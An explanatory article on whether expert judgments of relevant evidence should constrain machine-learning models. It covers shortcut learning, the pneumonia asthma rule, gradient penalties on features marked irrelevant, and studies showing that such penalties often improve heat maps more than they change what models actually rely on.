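# Should human judgments of relevant evidence limit the features a model may use?

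## What it means for people to decide which evidence a model may use

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an answer using a rule that nobody wrote. Its developers supply examples and a training procedure, which selects a combination of input properties that yields the right answers. Some computer scientists and legal scholars want people who know the subject to make part of that choice. These experts would say which properties count as evidence, and training, or a later edit to the model, would keep it from relying on the rest. Computer scientists often call the training version explanation-guided learning. Whether it improves a model depends on how good the human judgments are and on what is wrong with the evidence that people want to exclude.

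### Features, labels and shortcuts

A feature is any property of an input that a model can use for its prediction, whether or not people have a name for it. The features of a hospital record include age, temperature and earlier illnesses. Those of a photograph include textures, outlines and the brightness of every pixel. A label is the answer assigned to an example, such as "died" or "survived". Developers usually split their labeled examples at random into training data, which the training procedure uses to adjust the model, and test data, which they hold back to check whether the model also answers correctly on examples it was not trained on.

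Because the split is random, the training and test sets come from the same source, and any regularity in one will be in the other. A high test score therefore shows that the model will do well on more data of the same kind. It shows much less about how the model will do on data from another hospital or year. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

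*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the layout changed. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. People choose shape without thinking about it, but nothing in the pictures favors shape, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

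The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on that hospital's scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than others. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) measured how much a shortcut can reduce accuracy. They added a small gray square to a corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on the test for the same network with the ordinary digits.

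*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a textbook parable about a father who points out sports cars from a motorway bridge until his son feels sure he has understood. The son then calls an old red Beetle a sports car because he thinks all sports cars are red. The father can tell him that color is irrelevant. Ordinary training gives a model only inputs and answers, so it provides no way to tell the model the same thing.

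### The asthma rule

Most writers on the subject start from a medical case. In the mid-1990s a large project in the United States tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and returns to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died.

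Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but a less accurate method produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, yet the pattern was really in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that these patients probably also watched their breathing more closely and sought help sooner. That explanation came from the doctors on the project when the researchers asked them about the rule.

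The feature predicted correctly, and would have done so on the test data too, because the asthmatic patients there had received the same care. But the label did not fit the decision. The records show how often patients with asthma die when hospitals treat them aggressively, while the admission decision depends on how often they would die at home. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6 in 100 asthmatic patients die after intensive care and 20 in 100 would die without it. A model trained on the records learns the rate of 6 in 100, ranks these patients below the average of about 11 in 100, and marks them as safe to send home. Using the model would then cause the distribution shift, and no score on held-back records could have revealed this in advance.

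Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths who expects hospitals to go on treating asthmatics as they do now is better off keeping the asthma rule, because it makes the forecast more accurate. Only someone who wants to change the treatment has to remove the rule. An expert who marks asthma as misleading evidence is therefore judging it for a particular use, and the same judgment can be wrong for another.

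Nor is it obvious what should replace the rule. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature (and for a few pairs of features):

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + …

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to 10%. Age contributes about −0.25 below 50 and +0.35 from 85, so two otherwise average patients aged 40 and 87 have predicted risks of roughly 8% and 14%. Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods compared, and it had found the asthma pattern again.

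Setting the asthma score to zero removes the pattern. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for such edits, repairs the model this way, so that it predicts average risk for patients with asthma. But if the doctors are right, average is still too low. An expert can instead draw a positive score, but doctors know the direction of the effect much better than its size. The records hold few asthmatics who went without prompt care, and, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to vary patients' care to collect better data. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a repair that adds evidence instead of removing it. If the model were retrained with another feature closely correlated with asthma, the asthma score by itself would probably turn positive.

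Caruana considers deleting the asthma column a poor remedy. The 46 features also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could presumably recover much of the same pattern from them.

### Rules that hold and rules that experts recognize

Ross and colleagues open their paper with the asthma case (they describe the model as predicting hospital readmission, though it predicted death) and then define their aim. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if its rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". A rule can generalize, meaning that it keeps working on new data, without conforming to experts' knowledge, and it can conform without generalizing.

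| | Experts recognize the rule | Experts do not recognize the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule holds under new conditions | A very high fever raises the risk of dying from pneumonia | A history of skin cancer predicts the course of pneumonia (hypothetical) |
| The rule fails under new conditions | A familiar belief that the training data bear out by accident | The shade of a gray square gives away the digit |

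People agree about the fever and the gray square. A familiar belief that happens to be false is more dangerous than it looks, because expert review lets it through. The pneumonia model may contain an example, since the risk it assigns to age drops above 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect an accident of the data, which include very few patients over 95, though they allow that people who live that long may be unusually hardy. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests that doctors may treat patients more aggressively once they pass 100. Each account sounds sensible but calls for a different response, so choosing the first one that comes to mind does not settle what to do. The drop should be smoothed away if it is an accident and kept in the model if it reflects hardiness, but if it reflects better care, the problem is the same as with asthma.

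The dispute is about rules that hold but that experts do not recognize. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law-review article, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many and too entangled for a person to follow. It is nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but cannot say why they should hold. Their example is the skin-cancer rule in the table. Asthma and pneumonia both affect breathing, so a doctor can spot an error in the rule that links them. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, the doctor could neither explain the rule nor dismiss it. Selbst and Barocas call such findings "simply strange" and say machine learning's greatest value lies among them. In a real example, models can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, using a sign that eye doctors had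 not known to look for.

Selbst and Barocas find two views in the literature on how to treat a model's strange rules by default. Computer scientists who inspect models, Caruana among them, tend to remove the rules that are evidently wrong and keep the rest. Some legal scholars would keep the rules that evidently make sense and discard the rest unless someone can defend them. The law professor Pauline Kim, for example, discusses a finding that employees who install a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stay longer in their jobs. She would make it illegal to use such a link if nobody can meaningfully explain it and its use disadvantages a legally protected group more than others.

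Selbst and Barocas object that being able to tell a story about why a model works is weak evidence for or against it, because intuition leads people to reject valid models that are unfamiliar and accept false findings that fit their expectations. A well-known image model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which seems easy to explain because wolves live where it snows. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas could not agree from memory which animal had been in the snow, and they concluded that the opposite story would have convinced them just as well.

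Under the 2017 definition, a model that relies on a valid feature experts don't recognize is not right for the right reasons, however accurate it is. How much this matters in practice depends on what people mark. Ross and colleagues have people mark irrelevant features and add a training penalty for relying on them, so a feature that nobody thought of is allowed by default. Other methods have people mark the relevant part of an input and penalize reliance on anything outside it. This forbids by default every signal the annotators did not know about, even though nobody has judged it.

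### Three grounds for a ban

People may want to keep a feature out of a model for quite different reasons. One is that the feature will fail later. This objection applies to the hospital token on the X-ray, and to the asthma rule once hospitals act on it. The objection is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what is true, and evidence can overturn it. If the feature keeps working on data from the new conditions, the objection was mistaken.

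People may also object on normative grounds that using a feature is wrong even if it is accurate and will remain so. Selbst and Barocas discuss a thought experiment by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich in which musical taste predicts job performance and also correlates with membership in a protected group. An employer could confirm the prediction on any amount of new data without showing that it is acceptable to hire people based on their musical taste.

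The remaining reason to restrict a model's evidence is oversight, since people cannot check what the model is doing. For this reason, the researchers in the pneumonia project refused to try their neural networks on real patients. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining a network without asthmatic patients or changing those patients' labels, but they could not tell what else needed repair. They worried, for example, that pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and that a network had therefore learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights anyone can read, although on one of the project's datasets its AUC was 0.77 and the networks' was 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The readable model of 2015 gave their worry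 some support. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, which the original project had not noticed, and Caruana believes that the network had learned such patterns too.

Each ground for banning a feature needs its own answer. New data can lift an epistemic ban without affecting a normative one, while better tools for interpreting models could lift a ban based on oversight without any new facts about the feature. Arguments go wrong when a reply to one objection is treated as a reply to another. Grimmelmann and Westreich propose that if nobody can explain why musical taste predicts job performance, courts should presume that the model is detecting the protected group, unless the employer shows otherwise. Selbst and Barocas answer that some unknown third characteristic may explain both the taste and the performance. A missing explanation is a reason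 to investigate, but the proposal treats it as a reason to presume unfairness.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

On any of these grounds, people have to know which features a model relies on. With a large neural network, they depend on explanations, such as a heat map marking the parts of a photograph that mattered most for the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that two qualities of an explanation should be kept separate. These are plausibility, which is how well the explanation agrees with what people consider relevant, and faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model relies on.

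A model might answer "cow" whenever it detects grass. A heat map that highlights the cow would look plausible but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A heat map that highlights the grass would be faithful to the model and reveal its fault, but viewers may well think it a bad explanation. Asking them which map looks better would then select the wrong one. Erasing the grass and seeing whether the answer changes is a more useful check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment has no place in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need one. The worst case they describe is a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. Language models make the problem harder because their fluent explanations of themselves can hide a reliance on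 accidental correlations, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns.

Training a model to use evidence that people have approved often targets the model's explanations. It rewards heat maps that match a rationale, the part of the input that a person marked as the reason for the label. A model could learn to produce heat maps that highlight the cow while it still uses the grass to classify the image. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, conclude from their experiments that closer agreement with human rationales does not show that a model relies on the intended features.

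## Penalizing a model for using features marked irrelevant

Ross and colleagues also train a model through its explanations, but they use an explanation computed directly from the model, the input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. If brightening one pixel a little changes the predicted probability a lot, the gradient at that pixel is large. People mark the input values that should not affect the answer, and training pushes the gradients at those values toward zero.

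### The loss

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce a number, the loss, that normally measures how wrong the answers are. The method adds a term for wrong reasons. Human judgments enter through an annotation mask A, a table with a row for each training example n and a column for each input value d. The entry A(n,d) is 1 if value d should be irrelevant to the answer for example n, and 0 otherwise. The full loss is

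loss = −Σ y(n,k) · log ŷ(n,k) + λ1 · Σ [A(n,d) · G(n,d)]² + λ2 · Σ θ(i)²

The first term is the usual one. ŷ(n,k) is the probability the model gives to class k, and y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term grows when the correct answer gets a low probability. The last term, also standard, discourages large weights θ. The middle term is new. G(n,d) is the input gradient of the log probabilities, summed over all classes:

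G(n,d) = ∂/∂x(n,d) [log ŷ(n,1) + log ŷ(n,2) + …]

Multiplying by A drops every value that nobody marked. Ross and colleagues tried other versions and kept this one because it worked best. Using only the predicted class gave slightly less stable results, perhaps because that class switches abruptly at the boundary between two answers. Annotators can leave most rows of A at zero, since an unmarked example adds nothing to the middle term.

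The alternative, rewarding large gradients in the relevant places, is harder because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and many of them should be small. When a model is already sure that a digit is a 7, a slightly darker pixel in the 7 should change almost nothing. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, add that people usually find it easier to recognize a wrong reason than to specify the right one, and that a model rewarded for using the right region may go on using the shortcut as well. In their tests on pictures of clothes with telltale gray squares in the corners, a method that rewards the right region left accuracy at 58%, while the 2017 penalty raised it to 89%. On handwritten digits, the reward worked almost as well as the penalty.

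The penalty is also soft, so a model can still use a marked feature if the feature improves its answers enough, whether or not the mark was correct. Deleting the marked values would be simpler, but Ross and colleagues point out that masks may be imprecise even when people make them. Some later versions, such as the one in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), let people grade each value between 0 and 1 instead of choosing 0 or 1.

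λ1 sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually choose such a setting by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, which are labeled examples held back for this purpose. But if the validation images contain the same gray squares as the training images, a model that relies on the squares will score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a λ1 of 1,000. Test accuracy was highest in that range and changed little when λ1 was off by a factor of ten. With λ1 far too high, the network did no better than guessing. A model that gives the same output for every input has zero gradients, so it avoids the penalty completely. Developers can use this method without shortcut-free data, but Ross and colleagues needed such data to show that it works.

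### A two-feature example

Take a small model that estimates the probability p of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Its first input, x1, measures how dense the shadow on the lung is compared with the average. The second, x2, is 1 if the hospital's metal token is visible and 0 if not. The model is logistic, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w1·x1 + w2·x2. The two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p. The slope of log p with respect to an input is (1 − p) times that input's weight, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p times the weight. Adding them gives

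G = (1 − 2p) · w

for each input. Now compare two models on a scan with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 from a patient who has pneumonia.

| | Model using the token (w1 = 1, w2 = 2) | Model ignoring the token (w1 = 3, w2 = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score s | 3 | 3 |
| Probability p | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| First term of the loss | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Gradients for x1 and x2 | −0.91 and −1.81 | −2.72 and 0 |
| Penalty with no mask (A = 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
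| Penalty with the token masked (A = 0, 1), λ1 = 1 | 3.28 | 0 |

Both models give the right answer with the same confidence, so the first term is the same for both. The last term is slightly lower for the model that uses the token, because its squared weights add up to 5 and the other model's add up to 9. Marking that token as irrelevant in the mask is enough to give the other model the lower total loss.

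The penalty can also be zero when the model relies on the irrelevant feature. Suppose the token model is given a scan with a faint shadow (x1 = −2) and a visible token. The token raises the score to 0 and p from 0.12 to 0.5. At p = 0.5, 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty is too. This does little harm in a logistic model, because each input has a single weight and the penalty on other scans will correct it. But a neural network can depend on a feature for some inputs and not others, and the penalty only measures slopes at the training examples. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) fitted a small network to points with two features and penalized the second. The slope for the second feature was close to zero at every training point, but the boundary between the classes curved, so the network's answer still depended on that feature.

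### Experiments with known answers

Ross and colleagues first tried the penalty on Toy Color, a set of images five pixels wide and five high. Two rules separated its two classes equally well. In one class the four corner pixels all had the same color and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colors; in the other class neither was true. An ordinary network found the corner rule every time they trained it. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule. That took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, and at intermediate settings the network used a mixture of both rules. Putting the annotated examples into every training batch cut the number to 50. (Some masks also let the network learn from far fewer examples.)

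Both rules here were correct by construction, so neither was a shortcut. The penalty moved the network from one valid rule to the other, and it would have done so even if the second rule had been worse, as long as that rule fitted the training data. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020), which developed a related penalty, states that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

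The next two tests involved a bad rule. Ross and colleagues' network had scored only 55% in the test on the digits with gray squares, which they call Decoy MNIST. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9, in steps of 25. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%, its level on ordinary digits. Rieger and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues later got the same recovery with other networks.

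For Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues joined two unrelated datasets. Each of its 100 rows combines 30 measurements of a breast tumor with 4 measurements of an iris flower, and the species of the flower matches the class of the tumor. A network trained on two-thirds of the rows classified 92% of the rest correctly, on average over 350 random splits. When the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows, accuracy fell to 81%. A network trained with the flower columns marked irrelevant was almost equally accurate with and without them.

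In both cases the experimenters had planted the shortcut, so they already knew the right mask. The results show that the penalty can make a model follow a correct mask, but not whether a person working with real data would provide one. LIME, a popular explanation tool, alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the responses. On Iris-Cancer it identified only one important feature, a tumor measurement, so someone relying on it would have had no reason to mark the flower measurements irrelevant.

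### Choosing among models after training

Ross and colleagues also propose a variant, called find-another-explanation, for cases where nobody knows what to mark. It first trains a model with an empty mask. In each example, it then marks the input values whose gradients are at least two-thirds as large as the largest one, usually 2–5% of the total, and trains a second model under that mask. It adds the values with the largest gradients in the second model to the mask, trains a third model, and repeats until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then examines the models and picks the one with the best explanations.

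On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, barred from both, did no better than guessing, as expected, because no other rule existed. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy, though some of the last models relied on the gray squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flowers. Later models scored lower in training but higher on the test without flowers, even though no annotations marked the flowers as misleading.

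The expert therefore judges the models after training, and has to recognize a bad rule but not predict it. But the procedure marks as irrelevant whatever the previous model used most, whether it was good or bad, so if the first model was right, the later ones are likely to be worse. Someone still has to choose among them, and scores can't identify the right model when the data used for scoring contain the same shortcut. On Iris-Cancer, the model with the best training score was the one that used the flower features. Even without a known shortcut, scores may be a poor guide. Among 50 models of similar quality, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that those with good validation scores often did worse on the test data, and concluded that picking the top scorer was arbitrary.

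A model's reasons can also be hard to judge. In another experiment, a network classified messages as coming from an online forum about atheism or one about Christianity. It associated "church" with Christianity, which makes sense, and "edu" with atheism, which probably reflects who was posting. It also associated "freedom" with atheism, a link Ross and colleagues call debatable. Later models used different words that were mostly just as intuitive, but their test accuracy was unstable.

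The search can also stop too early. Ross gives a case with two features, either of which separates the classes perfectly. The first network draws a diagonal boundary that uses both, so the mask immediately covers both features and all later models train under the same penalty. Ross's solution is to train the models at the same time and penalize pairs whose gradients point in similar directions. Two networks trained this way each used a different feature. For decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, can now recover almost every tree that fits a dataset nearly as well as the best one. They argue that such collections let users apply knowledge that would be hard to write into a training objective.

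### What a mask-maker has to know

A person who puts a 1 in the mask is claiming that, where the model will be used, changing this value while holding the rest of the input fixed should not change the probability of any answer. The training data cannot support this claim, because in them the feature predicts the label. The person has to know it from another source, as Ross and colleagues knew that flowers have no bearing on tumors.

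For the penalty to work, the person marking irrelevant features must be right about them and must also find every other shortcut the model could use, because the penalty does nothing about unmarked features and may push the model toward them. The unmarked part of the input must still support a good rule, and the training data must be able to teach it. The person must also be able to locate the bad feature in enough individual examples. The main advantage of penalizing the wrong evidence is that the person does not need to know which rule is right.

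Heo and colleagues note that people usually design a mask against a shortcut they have already found a model using. Programs can then do much of the marking. Rieger and colleagues worked with photographs of skin lesions in which about half of the harmless cases, and none of the cancers, showed a colorful patch. Their program divided each photograph into regions and marked those that differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. This saved a lot of labor, but the rule assumes that patients have light skin, and on darker skin it could mark the skin itself.

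The asthma rule does not meet the first condition, because asthma matters to a patient's risk at home. Masking the asthma column would have the same fault as setting the asthma score to zero, because the model would ignore asthma instead of counting it as a danger. Ross and colleagues list instructions about the direction of a feature's effect as one possible extension.

### What a mask cannot express

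A mask marks places in the input, so it works best when the bad evidence is in a different place from the good evidence, as the gray squares are. In other images the two occupy the same pixels, so marking those pixels would remove both. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own color in training and inverted the colors in the test. The 2017 penalty, which reached 99.0% in their version of Decoy MNIST, scored 0.2% on the colored digits, the same as no penalty. Their own method reached 31% by penalizing the contributions of single pixels, which can show color but not shape.

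Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tested the same difficulty with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. One class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the cube was always gray. They marked the relevant objects in every training image and trained a network to match its heat maps to the marks. The heat maps improved, but accuracy on scenes with cubes of any color rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. In a version with seven classes, it rose more, from 84.5% to 89.3%. Even with its heat maps on the right cube, the network could still use the cube's color. They could instruct a different kind of model, which first lists each object's shape, size, material and color and then classifies each scene from the list, to ignore gray. Its accuracy on that class rose from 53% to 84%.

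Some misleading evidence is spread over the whole input, so a mask for it has to cover everything and gives no information about what to avoid. Dembinsky and colleagues met this problem with a color cast over entire images, and Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, met it with brightness. Dreyer and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, after brightening some of the images from one age group. One network was 78.8% accurate on normal images and 49.8% on brightened ones. Penalizing its gradients under a full-image mask changed neither figure. The researchers then labeled whole images as brightened or not, used the labels to find the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to brightening, and penalized sensitivity along that direction. Accuracy on brightened images rose to 77.7%. This method requires a person to identify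 the affected images but not the pixels at fault.

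## Whether these penalties change what the model relies on

An explanation penalty directly changes a model's explanations, but it may not change the model's behavior. Ross and colleagues could check the behavior on Decoy MNIST because the gray square in their test images no longer indicated the digit. Without such a test, researchers often report only that the model's explanations now overlap more with the areas people marked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting explanations, points out that this overlap can be perfect while the model relies on something outside the marked area.

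### Measuring behavior and explanations separately

Dembinsky and colleagues built a set of images to measure both. Each image shows a piece of clothing pasted onto a photograph, and the model has to classify the clothing as one of ten kinds. They added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the upper left corner, a background whose subject goes with the kind of clothing, or a color tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They tested each model on images where the shortcut matched as often as in training, and on images where it matched 10% of the time, which is chance level. Without any penalty, a stronger shortcut raised accuracy on the first test and lowered it on the second, so the models were using it.

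Since the researchers had pasted in the clothing themselves, they had an exact mask for every image. They compared four ways to use it, each adding one term to the ordinary loss. Two terms use extra training images. Sufficiency blanks out everything except the clothing and trains the model to give the same label. Uncertainty covers the clothing instead and penalizes a confident answer. The cover is a circle because a shirt-shaped hole would reveal the label. The other two terms constrain the explanation, a heat map of the input gradients scaled to add up to 1. Invariance penalizes the share of the heat map outside the clothing, so it is close to the loss that Ross and colleagues used. Alignment is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the heat map and the mask, so it is zero when the heat map covers the clothing evenly and nothing else.

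Sufficiency raised accuracy on the second test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, mostly where the shortcut was strong. Invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points but improved the heat maps most, increasing the share that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points. The accuracy gains somewhat overstate the benefit of all four terms, because the researchers set each term's strength to whatever gave the highest accuracy on the second test, which a developer without shortcut-free data could not do.

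To find out which evidence the models used, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested them on images showing only the clothing or only the shortcut. Ordinary networks trained with the colored square did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched only half of the training labels. Sufficiency most reliably shifted networks toward the clothing, both for the square and for strongly matched backgrounds. Invariance and alignment did so only in some settings. Uncertainty sometimes made a model worse at using the shortcut, but often made it worse at recognizing the clothing too. Every method had trouble with the tint, because it remains on a cut-out shirt.

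How much the heat maps improved also depended on the explanation method. Three of the six methods in the study use input gradients, which invariance and alignment train, and their maps improved clearly. The other three, including LIME, change parts of the input and record the effect on the output. Their maps improved less, and less consistently. One would expect this pattern if the training had changed the gradients more than it changed the model's use of evidence.

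The researchers tested faithfulness separately. They erased pixels step by step, starting with those rated most important in the heat map, then repeated this in the opposite order. After each step they recorded whether the model still gave its original answer. If the heat map is faithful, the answer should change early in the first run and late in the second. Their score adds up the differences between the two runs, giving early steps far more weight. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

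In one case, the faithfulness score fell across the explanation methods even though every other measure improved. The researchers used all four terms together to train a network on images where the colored square matched 95% of the labels. Accuracy rose under shift and on the clothing alone, accuracy on the square alone fell, and the heat maps moved onto the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heat maps had moved further toward the clothing than the model had. A high faithfulness score does not mean that a model's evidence is good. The network without the penalty could have very faithful heat maps because they highlighted the square, which the network did use.

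They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. They write that explanation penalties can still help when the marks come from the process that produced the data, as in a project on cracks in metal that derived its target explanations from the physical stress around the crack tip.

### Medical images

The clothing images are artificial, but Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar gap with chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two medical centers. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one center, and in the test 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the centers' images differed. In the other task, networks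 had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray was taken front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

The researchers compared ordinary training with several ways of using the masks. The 2017 penalty and a variant called GradMask both penalize gradients outside the mask. Another method trains on images in which the pixels outside the mask are scrambled. Activation difference penalizes a network when its internal activity for the full image differs from its activity for the scrambled one. The adversarial method also aims to make the two kinds of activity match, but it uses a second network trained to tell them apart. The table gives the results for pneumonia when the shortcut reverses in the test. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap is the area shared by the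 box and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover.

| Training | AUC under shift | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Scrambled images | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Activation difference | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask's heat maps overlapped most with the boxes, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Activation difference had the best AUC, although its heat maps overlapped slightly less with the boxes than those of the ordinary network. All the overlaps are small, so a link between overlap and AUC would be hard to detect. Overlap varied more in the heart task, where activation difference and GradMask improved both overlap and AUC. But the highest AUC in that task came from training on the scrambled images, which gave 0.77 against 0.70 for ordinary training,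 with an overlap of 0.38 against 0.40. That AUC varied a lot between training runs. Over all runs, Viviano and colleagues found that better-placed heat maps went with better generalization only on a synthetic set of crosses and boxes, and not on the X-rays. Several of the methods also did worse than ordinary training when there was no shift.

They suggest that the bad evidence may not be in a separate place, as with the colored digits, and that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. They do not claim that the link never exists, because their samples were small and their shifts extreme.

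### Training with random masks

Even when accuracy under shift improves, the human marks may not be the cause. Adding any extra term to a loss disturbs training, which can weaken a shortcut by itself. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image, but models often guess the answer from the question alone. The VQA-CP v2 dataset exposes this by changing how common the answers are between training and test. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test.

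Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points, and their developers credited better use of the image. HINT ranks the regions of an image by how strongly they affect the answer, and penalizes a ranking that differs from the one people gave. SCR penalizes a model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with human cues, with the same cues inverted so that irrelevant regions scored highest, and with random scores, which in one version they redrew on every pass through the data. The model without either penalty scored 40.1%.

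| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences within each column were not statistically significant. HINT trained on human cues and HINT trained on the other cues were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

The gain from HINT with human cues came mostly from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. Accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on counting questions and from 47.2% to 47.5% on the rest, and it fell by about ten points on the training data. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss made the model lose its tendency to answer "no", which helps in a test where "yes" is more common. On the original dataset, where answer frequencies do not change, both methods lowered accuracy.

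They then left out the cues altogether and added a term that pushes the score of every possible answer toward zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

loss = error(predicted scores, correct answers) + λ · error(predicted scores, all zeros)

With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9%, about the same as HINT and SCR, even though the term used no information about the images.

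Training with human cues raised the rank correlation between the model's region scores and human attention from 0.01 to 0.10, while random cues raised it to about 0.05. But even after training with human cues, the most influential region for 70% of HINT's correct answers was not among the three that people considered most relevant. So the eight-point gain was real, but the developers had the wrong explanation for it. This does not rule out that a different method could benefit from the same human cues.

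### Replies to the random-mask result

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) proposed such a method and tested it with the same control. The method combines the four terms that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested one by one. On a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, it raised accuracy under shift from 36.8% to 43.8%, while with random masks accuracy fell to 33.3%. The best competing method without human marks, which blanks out random parts of the image during training, reached 39.1%. On two sets of photographs, VISFIS beat ordinary training by about 3.1 and 2.5 points, and random masks again did worse than no masks.

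So the marks mattered to the method as a whole. Ying and colleagues also randomized the masks for one term at a time, leaving the others intact. With random masks for sufficiency, accuracy fell to 36.7%, erasing the whole gain. It fell to 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. For invariance it was 44.2%, slightly higher than with the real masks. The term closest to the original explanation penalty therefore worked just as well without human knowledge, as Shrestha and colleagues would have predicted. Alignment did depend on the masks, but training a model toward a random target can itself do harm, so we can't tell from the drop how much the real masks contributed. Used alone, alignment raised accuracy by 4.8 points, far more than in the clothing images. The inputs here were lists of detected objects instead of pixels, and Ying and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply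 to pixels.

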